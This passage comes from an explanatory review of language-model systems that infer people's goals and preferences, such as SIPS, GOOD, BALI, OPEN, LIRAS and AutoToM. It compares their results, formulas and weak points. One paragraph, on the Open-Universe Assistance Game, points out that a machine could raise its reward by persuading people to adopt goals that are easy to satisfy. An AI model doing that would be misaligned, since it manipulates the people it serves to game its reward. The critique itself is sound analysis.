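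| Kind of scenario | People with each other | Open-ended SIPS | Exact inference | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a partial word is enough | 0.508 | 0.355 | 0.332 | 0.339 |
| Some moves rule out an obvious guess | 0.456 | 0.375 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| Early moves are misleading | 0.386 | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.265 |
| The word is long or uncommon | 0.428 | 0.355 | 0.327 | 0.310 |
| All scenarios | 0.439 | 0.342 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

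The second table shows the average probability each gave to the true word. The figures are low because they include early points in the game, when the moves fit many words.

| Kind of scenario | People | Open-ended SIPS | Exact inference | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a partial word is enough | 13.7% | 19.3% | 15.7% | 14.4% |
| Some moves rule out an obvious guess | 17.9% | 23.4% | 19.4% | 14.8% |
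| Early moves are misleading | 11.2% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| The word is long or uncommon | 11.9% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| All scenarios | 13.9% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

SIPS was closer to people than either alternative in every kind of scenario, and it matched them most closely when run with only two words at a time (0.354 overall). Planning mattered most where a move ruled out an obvious guess. In one round, the player put an M on an F, which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". This shift appeared in the results from people, SIPS and exact inference, but not in those from guessing alone.

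When early moves were misleading, guessing alone was slightly more accurate than SIPS. In one of these rounds the word was "mother", but the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom". People held on to those words for a while, and so did SIPS with two words at a time, because it carries old hypotheses forward. Guessing alone keeps no hypotheses from one move to the next, so it had none to discard.

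SIPS could be more accurate than exact inference, which it is meant to approximate, because exact inference gives the best possible answers only when the scorer's assumptions are correct. Here the researchers had chosen the words themselves and tuned the scorer to match people's guesses. The proposer's preference for half-built words may also have made up for a weak planner. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a more careful planner, the accuracy of exact inference rose to 18.6% and that of SIPS with ten words to 19.1%, nearly closing the gap. Exact inference then took 38 seconds per move, compared with about one second for SIPS.

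With a shorter list, SIPS can be slower to infer rare words. In one round the word was "chump", and the moves also fit "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability by the tenth step. SIPS with two words at a time mostly missed it until the twelfth and last step, as did most people. The prior for "chump" was low in both programs, but exact inference had the word on its list from the start, while SIPS could consider it only after the proposer suggested it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could measure this delay only because a dictionary lists every possible answer.

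### Inferring a goal from conversation

A planner can't estimate how probable a sentence is, so researchers have used language models for that. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate the likelihood of an instruction. Their program's inferences about a team's goal in a grid world had a correlation of 0.96 with people's. The program inferred goals faster and with more certainty from actions and instructions together than from actions alone.

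Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, applied a similar idea to goals that nobody had listed in advance. Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), keeps a list of goals written in plain language. For each goal, a language model role-plays a person who has it, and the likelihood is the probability that the model, in that role, would produce what the user said. If the candidates are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles" and the user asks for something sweet, the request is more probable in the cocoa role. Dividing each likelihood by the sum over all goals gives the posterior under equal priors. The list also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person without a stated goal. If the user's words are most probable in that role, GOOD has a language model propose new goals.

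This is a real likelihood, but its accuracy depends on how well the model imitates people. A manager short of time might say "sort out the report" whatever she wanted, and a model that expects more explicit requests would misjudge how much the phrase reveals about her goal.

The researchers tested GOOD on a shopping assistant and a simulated household robot, with a language model playing the user. Human raters scored the results significantly higher than those of a version that asked a language model for the most likely goal without calculating likelihoods. But they did not score GOOD significantly higher than a version without goals, which passed the whole conversation to the model that chose the actions. With 13 raters for shopping and 19 for the robot, the study could have missed a small difference.

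### An assistance game with a changing set of goals

Ma and colleagues later gave GOOD a formal basis, which they call the Open-Universe Assistance Game. In the standard assistance game, the human has one fixed θ from a set Θ that the designer supplies. In the open-universe version, the human has a set of goals that can change at every step, so the state of the game at time t is

(s_t, {g_t¹, g_t², ...})

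where s_t is the state of the world and each g is a goal. The rule for how the game moves from one state to the next also covers how the set of goals changes. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. The manager might start with "sort out the report", then add "use the new sales figures" and "keep it to one page". If the program produces a one-page report with the old figures, it satisfies one of the last two goals and earns one point for them.

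Counting goals is a crude way to measure reward, because a shopper's allergy counts for as much as a preferred brand, even though ignoring the allergy could put someone in hospital. Letting the set of goals change in response to what the machine does is also a problem, because the machine could raise its reward by talking people into goals that are easy to satisfy. Ma and colleagues don't work through this case, although the 2024 version lists persuasion by the machine as something to study later.

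Solving the game exactly is intractable, so GOOD serves as an approximation, with no claim that it is optimal or converges. The newer version of GOOD no longer role-plays users to get a likelihood. Each hypothesis is now a set of up to eight goals, which may be vague or specific. After a round of conversation, a language model writes a few new sets that differ from the existing ones. Under a separate prompt, a model chooses which sets to remove because they are irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. The program also drops sets that lose too many comparisons, but always keeps one placeholder set to represent any other goal.

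### Why a win rate is not a likelihood

The newer GOOD has two ways to rank the sets. In the simpler one, a language model reads the conversation and picks the most likely set. In the other, the program samples 30% of all possible pairs of sets and asks a language model which set in each pair better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If the model answers that both are equally likely, each gets a smaller number of win points. If it answers that both are equally unlikely, each gets a smaller number of loss points.

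The program then treats each set's record as evidence about its "true" win rate, using a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1:

α = win points + 1, β = loss points + 1

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

This β is a count of losses, unrelated to the β that measures rationality. The program acts on a set if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. For example, if "update the figures" wins all three of its comparisons, α is 7 and β is 1. The mean is then 0.875 and the variance is 0.012, so the program starts updating the figures. After only two wins, the mean would be 0.83, and the program would treat the set as uncertain and might ask a question about it. A set that has lost once needs eight wins to reach the threshold.

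The Beta distribution is standard Bayesian statistics, but here it describes how often a set of goals wins, not the probability that the person has those goals. The win rate depends on which other sets are on the list. If the language model adds several silly ones, "update the figures" will beat them all and its mean will rise, though the manager hasn't said or done anything new. More comparisons also shrink the variance, even when they all concern the same conversation. Repeating the question shows how consistent the language model is, but its answers may be consistently wrong. With a real likelihood, the program becomes more certain only when the person provides more evidence.

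The means don't add up to one either, so two sets that mean nearly the same thing can both pass 0.85. This avoids splitting one hypothesis's probability among its different wordings. But the program can't add up the means of all the sets that involve changing her wording, as it could with the posteriors in the manager's table.

Any language model can compare two options, but role-playing requires the probability of the user's exact words, so the 2024 version had to use an open model. Ma and colleagues also cite evidence that language models give steadier judgments when they compare pairs. *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, an earlier abstract, describes GOOD as simulating users with different intents to get its probabilities. The current version uses simulated users only to supply the conversations for the tests.

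### GOOD on groceries, robots and code

Ma and colleagues tested the newer GOOD on grocery shopping, controlling a simulated household robot, writing Python functions, and fixing issues in existing code. A language model played each user from a written profile, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who wants to bake a cake that isn't too sweet, and was prompted not to reveal its preferences too quickly. They compared GOOD with one system that gave the full conversation to the model that planned the actions, and another that gave it only a summary.

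In all four areas, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat these systems on the final result, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is a fairly weak claim because GOOD had seven configurations, with different models and ranking methods, while each of the other systems had one. GOOD's lead was larger for the robot and for code than for groceries, where many different baskets would satisfy the same person.

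Language models scored the main tests. In a smaller check on groceries and four of the robot profiles, human raters used the same rubric as the model. The table shows the scores for the final basket or the robot's actions.

| Method | Groceries, human raters | Groceries, model as judge | Robot, human raters | Robot, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal list | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
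| GOOD, model picks the likeliest set | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |

People preferred both versions of GOOD to the system without a goal list, so keeping a list seems to help, at least with GPT-4.1-mini, the older and smaller model in this check. It is less clear whether the explicit calculation helps. For the robot, the model that acted as judge scored pairwise comparisons 28 points above picking the most likely set, but human raters scored the two methods less than two points apart, and for groceries they slightly preferred the simpler method. Ma and colleagues argue that the judge model is a reasonable substitute for human raters because its scores correlate with theirs at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. But each correlation is based on only the three pairs of averages in the table, which are too few to establish much.

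GOOD's largest advantage was in interpretability, which measured whether a judge could trace each action back to the system's beliefs about the user's goals. The other systems keep no such beliefs, and the scoring explicitly penalises systems that show no reasoning about goals. The researchers acknowledge that the large gap is by design. A high score shows that GOOD has a readable list of beliefs and that its actions are consistent with them, but not that the list caused the actions, since the planner also reads the conversation.

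### Combining words and actions

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (December 2025) describes BALI, a cooking robot that infers a person's goal from both their words and their actions. GOOD uses only words, and SIPS uses only actions. For example, a person might tell BALI that they want a quick Italian dinner and then start boiling water. A language model lists likely dishes based on the request and the actions so far, and another model rates how well each dish fits. Because the scores are ratings of fit, BALI's beliefs about the goal aren't strictly a posterior.

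To choose an action, BALI builds a tree of possible next steps, alternating between the robot and the person. A language model rates how relevant each action a is to each likely dish g and each stated preference l. The action's score is a weighted sum of the ratings:

S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

Here F is a rating and each w sets how much it counts. The robot takes the first step of the branch with the highest total score, sees what the person does, and plans again. Fetching pasta may score well under several dishes, so the robot can help before it knows which dish the person wants.

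BALI also asks questions when the entropy of its beliefs, divided by the maximum possible entropy (the logarithm of the number of goals), exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. After the manager pastes in the sales figures, the entropy over her four possible intents is 1.08 bits out of a maximum of 2, or 54%, so BALI would ask a question if the penalty were below 0.54.

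BALI picks the question with the largest expected drop in entropy, but it simplifies the calculation by assuming that every answer is equally likely, which can lead to bad choices. Under that assumption, asking the manager "Do you want copies printed?" has an expected gain of 0.58 bits, and "Do you want the figures updated?" has 0.46. With the correct probabilities, the gains are 0.1 and 0.8 bits. The assumption favours the question about copies because a "yes" would remove all uncertainty about her goal, even though she would almost certainly say "no".

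### Why BALI sometimes did better without a list

The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking tasks, each with a pair of preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and a target chosen from 30 recipes. The robot had no list of recipes in the open setting and all 30 in the closed setting. The simulated cook never made mistakes, so the robot caused any extra steps. The table gives the average number of extra steps per task and the share of time steps in which the robot's top guess at the recipe was right. GOOD here is the 2024 version. For the other methods, the table shows results with a small language model where there was a choice of model.

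| Method | Extra steps, open | First guess right, open | Extra steps, closed | First guess right, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 6.20 | 53.5% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 4.98 | 49.1% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 1.92 | 62.5% |
| BALI with questions | 4.10 | 75.2% | 1.64 | 64.0% |

In the open setting, BALI without questions was barely better than GOOD or a language model alone at naming the recipe, but it made far fewer mistakes, so most of that gain came from planning for several possible dishes rather than from better goal inference. Naming the recipe improved only when BALI could ask questions, and it asked about two per task. With a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, BALI with questions reached 78.9% and made 3.12 extra steps. GOOD was at a disadvantage because it relies on conversation, and the simulated cook offered only a short statement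 of preferences.

With questions, BALI guessed the recipe correctly 75.2% of the time without a list of possible recipes and 64.0% of the time with one. The language model alone and GOOD also did better without the list. The true recipe was always among the 30 on the list, so a missing recipe can't explain the lower scores with the list.

A more likely explanation is that the researchers graded guesses differently in the two settings. The 30 recipes covered only six types, such as pasta, stew and smoothie, so many were close variants. A robot with the list has to pick the exact recipe, while a robot without it can describe the dish in its own words, and a broad description might count as correct. The main text doesn't explain how the researchers matched such descriptions to recipes. The other results for the open setting are also hard to reconcile. With questions, BALI's last wrong guess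 came on average 6% to 7% of the way through a task. If every guess after that was right, the first guess should have been right at least 93% of the time, but it was right only 75% to 79% of the time. The researchers may have used a looser standard of correctness for one measure than for the other.

Extra steps are a safer comparison because the researchers counted them the same way in both settings. Having the list, which included the true goal, reduced extra steps for every method and cut BALI's by more than half. BALI did best when it had both the 30 recipes and a bank of known ways to make each one. It then took 0.12 extra steps without questions and none with them, and with questions its first guess was right 95% of the time.

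BALI also ran on a real robot arm in three trials with members of the research group. In one, the person asked for something quick and began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. Both the simulations and the trials assumed the person's goal stayed the same throughout.

### Proposing features instead of goals

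A language model can also write the features that a conventional Bayesian model uses to describe a person's preferences. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that infers which news articles someone would like to read. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and writes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, ranked by how much they are likely to matter. Each hypothesis is then a list of ten weights representing how much the person likes or dislikes each feature.

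The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options:

P(choose A over B | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B))))

Here φ lists which features an option has, θ lists the weights, and θ·φ adds up the weights of the features present. Suppose option A combines science and food, and option B combines politics and celebrities. If someone's weights are 1.5 for science, −0.5 for politics and zero for the rest, θ·φ is 2 higher for A than for B, and they choose A 88% of the time. If their weights had the opposite signs, they would choose A 12% of the time. Seeing the person pick A therefore multiplies the odds of the first set of weights relative to the second by about seven.

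OPEN keeps a set of these weight lists as particles and updates them after every answer. To choose a question, it computes the expected information gain of every comparison between two options with two features each and picks the highest. GPT-4 then turns that comparison into an ordinary question with made-up example articles. GPT-4 never estimates the probability of a hypothesis, so the scoring is Bayesian given the features, apart from the particle approximation.

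Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers measured how much, and how early, the answers improved predictions of those choices. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN's weights predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did when it read the conversation. The comparisons OPEN chose also worked better than those GPT-4 chose. GPT-4 did much better with open-ended questions than with comparisons, though still not as well as OPEN, which can't use free-form answers. Newer models might make better use of the conversation than GPT-4 did.

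People also became much worse at expressing their preferences when they saw the raw comparisons, as lists of zeros and ones with a key to the features, instead of the language model's wording. Asking people directly was no substitute for inferring the weights, because their own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers kept only the order of its weights.

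OPEN considers infinitely many possible weights, but every hypothesis uses the same ten features. If a reader mostly wants short articles and none of the features concerns length, OPEN will attribute their choices to the topics those articles happened to cover. The robot arm made a similar mistake when it attributed a push on a tilted cup to distance from the table. Handa and colleagues list the fixed features as a limitation and suggest that a later version could ask the language model for new ones when the system becomes more uncertain.

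## What can plain-language hypotheses express that a fixed list cannot?

A system whose hypotheses are sentences can consider any rule or goal that the proposer puts into words, while OPEN is limited to a fixed set of features. In two experiments, researchers tested whether this flexibility matters in practice by choosing rules that older, hand-built systems could not represent.

### Rules that the formal languages left out

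Ellis invented two new rules for the game about "wudsy" shapes. Under one, a shape is wudsy if it has the most common colour in its set, and under the other, if it has the least common. In a set of three blue shapes and one green, the blue shapes follow the first rule and the green one follows the second. The next set might have mostly green shapes, so no rule about a particular colour works.

Sixteen people, mostly from Ellis's department, each tried to learn one of the two rules over 15 sets. The system kept the prior that Ellis tuned on the older data, which included neither rule. It predicted that people would learn "most common colour" after two sets, and they did. It predicted four sets for "least common colour", and people needed three.

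The program-learning system with 28 hand-picked operations could not have learned either rule, however long it searched. Its operations could check a shape's colour, compare the sizes of two shapes, or test whether something was true of every shape in a set. They could not compare how many shapes there were of each colour, because the researcher who chose them did not have such rules in mind.

The human results are rough, with about eight people per rule. Ellis also chose the rules knowing that the older system lacked them, so the test doesn't show how often such gaps come up. A programmer could close this gap by adding a counting operation, but would have to notice it first, while the sentence-based system needed no change.

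Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues did a similar test with Zendo, using the rule "the majority of blocks is red". Earlier researchers had designed a formal language specifically for Zendo, but it could not express this rule. Both the system and the twenty people tested found the rule 30% to 40% of the time.

The researchers also compared plain and formal language on the ten original Zendo rules. The log likelihood of people's answers, where higher means a better fit, was −1,479 for LLM-SMC-S with fuzzy plain-language rules and −1,539 for the best model that used formal language. Thirty people gave eight answers for each rule, or 2,400 in all, so the average probability per answer was about 0.54 for plain language and 0.53 for formal language, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The two systems also search for rules in different ways, so the language may not be the cause of this small difference.

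Ellis's system turns its sentences into Python, which can express any computation, so Python programs could in principle have served as the hypotheses all along. The difficulty was searching through them. Ellis points out that the system can be seen as a search over programs with an unusual prior:

P(program) = Σ P(sentence) × P(program | sentence)

The sum runs over all sentences. A program is probable if people might naturally describe it in words that the language model would translate into that program. The sentences therefore make a very large space of programs searchable, which a longer list of operations would not do.

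Designers can still narrow the space of hypotheses without meaning to. In LLM-SMC-S, the researchers prompted the language model to make first guesses that avoided negative rules, such as "there is no green block", and rules about number, such as "there are two blue blocks". They wanted short guesses that later revisions could build on, and they found that avoiding negative rules improved the results. But one of the ten Zendo rules was "nothing is upright", which a language model that obeyed the prompt could reach only by revising an earlier guess or wording the rule positively.

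### Writing the model of the person

To score a goal, a program also needs a model of the situation and of how people behave in it. In the key-and-gem puzzles, the designers wrote that model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote it instead.

LIRAS takes a written description of a situation, a series of video frames and a question about what the person in them wants or believes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, translates the description into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, listing the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them and the possible actions. Gemini then writes a model of the person, including their possible goals and beliefs, the costs of their actions and what they can see. It also reads each frame, one grid cell at a time, so that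 the program can work out which action the person took. The program then infers the person's goals and beliefs by ordinary inverse planning, using the formula for roughly rational choice and treating every initial possibility as equally likely.

The researchers tested LIRAS on two older experiments and five versions of the key-and-gem puzzles. In one experiment, a student looks for lunch on a campus but can't see every food truck. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table shows how closely each system's answers correlated with people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match. In the middle column, Gemini wrote the same models but answered the questions itself, without the explicit calculation. The last column shows results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

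| What the system inferred | LIRAS | LIRAS without the calculation | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs about the trucks | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Student's preferred truck | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of the astronaut's packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gem, standard rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gem, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
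| Gem, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gem, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gem, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

LIRAS averaged 0.77, compared with 0.24 without the calculation and 0.63 for o3, although o3 did slightly better on three of the nine measures. Gemini's description of the situation was good enough for a planner to use, but Gemini could not draw the right conclusions from it.

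LIRAS also adapted when only the written rules changed. In one puzzle, the player walks past some nearby blue keys towards one at the top right. Under the standard rules, both people and LIRAS rated gem B the most likely goal, since a player who wanted another gem would have taken a closer key. When the rules instead let one key open every door of its colour, the key at the top right was just as useful for reaching gem A, and both people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely. The other models still rated gem B more likely.

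For each scenario, LIRAS keeps the first model that runs without errors. The researchers saw little variation among the models that ran, because the descriptions spelled out the rules, the possible actions and the size of the grid. The request "Sort out the report" comes with no such description, so different models of the manager could all run without errors and give different results. If the model LIRAS keeps is wrong, the posterior over goals will also be wrong, without any sign of the error.

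### Letting the system choose what to model

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model choose which mental states to include, propose possible values for each one, and estimate all the probabilities that connect them. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them into a bouquet. The first probabilistic model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, and it gives a 50% probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. The system then adds her goal and her action, because choosing those roses for a bouquet is evidence about what she believes.

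It decides whether to add something by calculating a utility:

U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer and α is a penalty for complexity. If U is still too low after the system adds mental states, it includes an earlier moment in the story and tries again.

Across five sets of questions about people's mental states, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o, which AutoToM uses to make its estimates, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. When the researchers chose the mental states by hand, AutoToM scored 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy by less than two points. In the later conference version, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM also beat large reasoning models.

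AutoToM's utility rewards certainty, though, not how well a model explains what the person did. Suppose one model of the manager assumes that she always pastes things where she means to, and gives "update the figures" a probability of 95%. A second allows for her pasting into the wrong window and gives it 76%. AutoToM would prefer the first because it is simpler and more certain, even if she often uses the wrong window. Domke's weights, by contrast, depend on how probable each model makes the data.

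ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has a language model write Python programs that reproduce a person's behaviour, such as "patrol the grid clockwise", without representing goals or beliefs. It weighs the programs by sequential Monte Carlo, with a prior that favours short ones. In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. It predicted repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", more accurately than people did, but was less accurate than they were when the person had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

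### The language of the scorer

In each of these systems, the proposer can write almost anything, but a hypothesis affects the posterior only if the scorer can compare it with the evidence. The scorer's language therefore also limits which hypotheses the system can use.

LIRAS can't handle continuous quantities because its planning notation uses discrete facts and actions. If a proposer wrote that a robot should grip a cup gently, LIRAS couldn't represent how hard the robot was gripping.

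The description of the evidence can also leave out details needed to test a hypothesis. For Zendo, the researchers converted each picture to text that listed each block's colour, size and orientation, whether it was on the ground, and what it touched. The language model could propose "the red block is to the left of the blue one", but the text didn't include positions, so no program could check that rule. The researchers knew when they designed the text that none of the ten rules depended on positions.

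Some researchers deliberately restrict the scorer's language. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) concerns ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. To explain a wrong answer from a person or a machine, a language model edits the program that solves the puzzle, using only a language built for changing grids. This keeps the explanations precise enough to run, but if someone lost count, that mistake has to be explained as a different rule.

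ROTE needs a list of possible actions because it assigns probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides the remaining ε equally among the others. With ε = 0.1, each unpredicted action gets 0.02 in the grid world, which has six actions, and about 0.006 in a simulated household with 19. Jha and colleagues predicted only these broad actions in the household, partly because AutoToM, one of the systems they compared ROTE with, needs a fixed list. A fixed list could not cover every way the manager might change her report.

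### "Make it sound less defensive"

Suppose the manager wants the report to sound less defensive, and the proposer writes exactly that. The hypotheses now include her real goal. The program has seen her change "The delay was not our fault" to "We should have flagged the delay sooner". To score that goal, it needs the probability that she would make this edit if she had it.

Python has no function for defensiveness, so a programmer might count phrases from a list, such as "not our fault" and "as we warned you". Suppose that under the hypothesis "less defensive", the scorer gives a likelihood of 0.3 to an edit that removes a listed phrase and 0.02 to any other edit. Under the rival hypothesis, "correct the facts", it gives every edit 0.1. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, an edit that removes a listed phrase raises the probability of "less defensive" to 75%.

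Then she changes "We were told that the data was ready" to "We did not check the data". A reader would notice that she has stopped blaming someone else. But neither sentence contains a listed phrase, so the likelihood is 0.02, and the probability of "less defensive" falls to 38%. If the scorer had detected the change in tone and given this edit 0.3 as well, the probability would have risen to 90%. The right hypothesis was on the list from the start, but it lost because the likelihood function was wrong. This is also misspecification, and a better proposer wouldn't fix it.

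### A language model as the judge

Ellis suggested that a neural network could compare sentences with evidence directly, instead of translating them into Python, to allow "fuzzier comparisons". For example, a language model can classify "We were told that the data was ready" as shifting the blame without a list of phrases to match. Comparing them directly largely removes the limit on which goals a system can score, but the likelihoods are then only as good as the language model's judgment.

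Tone is hard for such a judge to score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that AutoToM's likelihoods could be inaccurate when several hypotheses were similar. For the manager, the proposer would probably write "less defensive", "more apologetic" and "more candid" together. An assistant that settled on "more apologetic" might add an apology that admits legal liability. A programmer can check the judge's scores against a word count for a goal like "shorten the report", but for tone the only check is to ask people, who may disagree with the judge. In the tests of GOOD on the simulated robot, a model acting as judge rated two methods very differently, though people rated them almost the same.

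Combining the two kinds of scorer causes another problem, because their numbers measure different things. Suppose code scores "shorten" by spreading its probability over every sentence the manager could have written, so any exact sentence gets perhaps one in a million. If a language model then rates "less defensive" at 0.6, that goal will win whatever she does.

One remedy is to sort every edit into a few categories, such as "softens the tone", "cuts text" and "changes a fact", and have the language model estimate the probability of each category under each goal. These probabilities can add up to one and can be compared across goals. But someone has to write the categories, so they are also a fixed list, of possible evidence rather than possible goals. If "softens the tone" covers both admitting a mistake and adding an apology, the program can't use the edits to tell "more candid" from "more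 apologetic".

Stronger language models should make better judges. The forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a strict test of reasoning about beliefs. A model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro now all score above 60, while people score 87.5. This consistency matters for a scorer because it judges the same edit under each goal in turn. If it interprets the edit differently for "more candid" than for "more apologetic", it will shift the posterior without any new evidence from the manager.

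## What happens when the right hypothesis is never proposed?

Even a perfect scorer can weigh only the intents that the proposer generated. Suppose a manager asks for help to "sort out the report", and the language model proposes proofreading, shortening and printing, but not updating the figures. When she then pastes in her new sales figures, the scorer applies the same priors and likelihoods to the same three intents, so it can't infer that she wants the figures updated.

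| Intent | Prior × likelihood | Posterior with all four intents | Posterior without "update the figures" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 0.020 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Shorten | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Update the figures | 0.120 | 0.76 | not listed |
| Print copies | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The three remaining products add up to 0.037 instead of 0.157. Dividing by the smaller total makes each posterior 4.2 times as large, so all the posterior probability goes to three poor explanations.

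More evidence doesn't add a missing intent to the list. If the manager pastes in a second block of figures with the same likelihoods, the four-intent program assigns a 98% probability to her wanting the figures updated, while the three-intent program assigns 56% to her wanting proofreading.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that scoring a language model on a fixed set of answers is valid only if the tester reports the probability that the model gives to everything outside the set. If the listed answers have a total probability of M, leaving the rest out adds −log M to the model's error. A tester can compute M by adding up the probabilities of the listed answers. In the manager's example, we can calculate that M is 0.24 only because the table includes the missing intent. A working program has no prior or likelihood for an intent that nobody wrote, so it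 can't compute M.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Let q be the chance that a single draw from the language model names the right intent. The chance that S independent draws all miss it is

P(all miss) = (1 − q)^S

If each independent draw has probability q of proposing the right intent, 50 draws all miss about 8% of the time when q = 0.05 and 95% of the time when q = 0.001. A 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/q draws, which is about 60 when q = 0.05 and about 3,000 when q = 0.001. When a proposer writes several intents in one reply, the draws aren't independent. It can avoid repeating itself, which may help, but it can also get stuck on one reading of the request.

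The formula describes one request, and q varies from request to request. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at test problems, therefore averages over the problems:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

Here p is the chance that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. Suppose p is 0.05 for half of the manager's requests and 0.001 for the other half. Putting the average, 0.0255, into the simple formula gives a 27% chance that all 50 draws miss. The true figure is 51%, because nearly all the requests with p = 0.001 fail. Doubling the draws to 100 lowers it only to 46%.

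*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows how this happens across whole benchmarks. The chance of failing a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But when a benchmark has enough problems with a near-zero chance of success, the average failure rate falls more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. For example, if it fell as the inverse square root, halving it would take four times as many attempts.

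This is why a guarantee that holds with unlimited samples says little about a real program. Importance sampling eventually gives the right posterior for any q above zero, but how long that takes depends on how far the proposer's habits are from the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting the number of draws needed is about

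S ≈ exp(D), where D = Σ posterior(h) × ln(posterior(h) / q(h))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the proposal distribution matches the posterior. If the posterior is almost certain of an intent that the proposer writes one time in a thousand, D is about ln 1,000, and the formula gives about 1,000 draws. Even that many draws have a 37% chance of missing the intent. The manager makes her request only once, and a program limited to 50 draws has about a 95% chance of missing her intent.

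### How often models write the right hypothesis

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, measured coverage directly. They used 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers, such as "order all the unique elements from largest to smallest". In each trial, GPT-4o saw up to ten examples and wrote 64 hypotheses. A language model then compared each hypothesis with the true rule in a separate call.

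At least one of the 64 hypotheses was right in 46.4% of trials. Some misses were unavoidable because the first of the 11 trials for each rule came before any examples, but those trials were only 9% of the total. GPT-4o then condensed the 64 hypotheses into eight, and dropped the right one in 26% of the trials where the original list had included it. In 5,500 trials, the condensed list never contained a right rule when the original list had none.

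When neither list had the right rule, later steps still led the system to predict the next example correctly 37% of the time. But nearly half of the programs that passed this test did not match the true rule, so prediction accuracy overstates how often the system found it.

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, do better, but extra attempts still help them a lot. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that models carry out on a computer. With five attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one success rises by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. So on many tasks, a strong model can produce the right answer but usually doesn't.

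Hidden goals are closer to the manager's case. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) built 500 planning problems in five settings, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. A simulated person had a goal with two to six parts but had told the robot only some of them. The language model received the stated parts, the robot's situation, and the plan the person expected the robot to follow. It had to name the whole goal.

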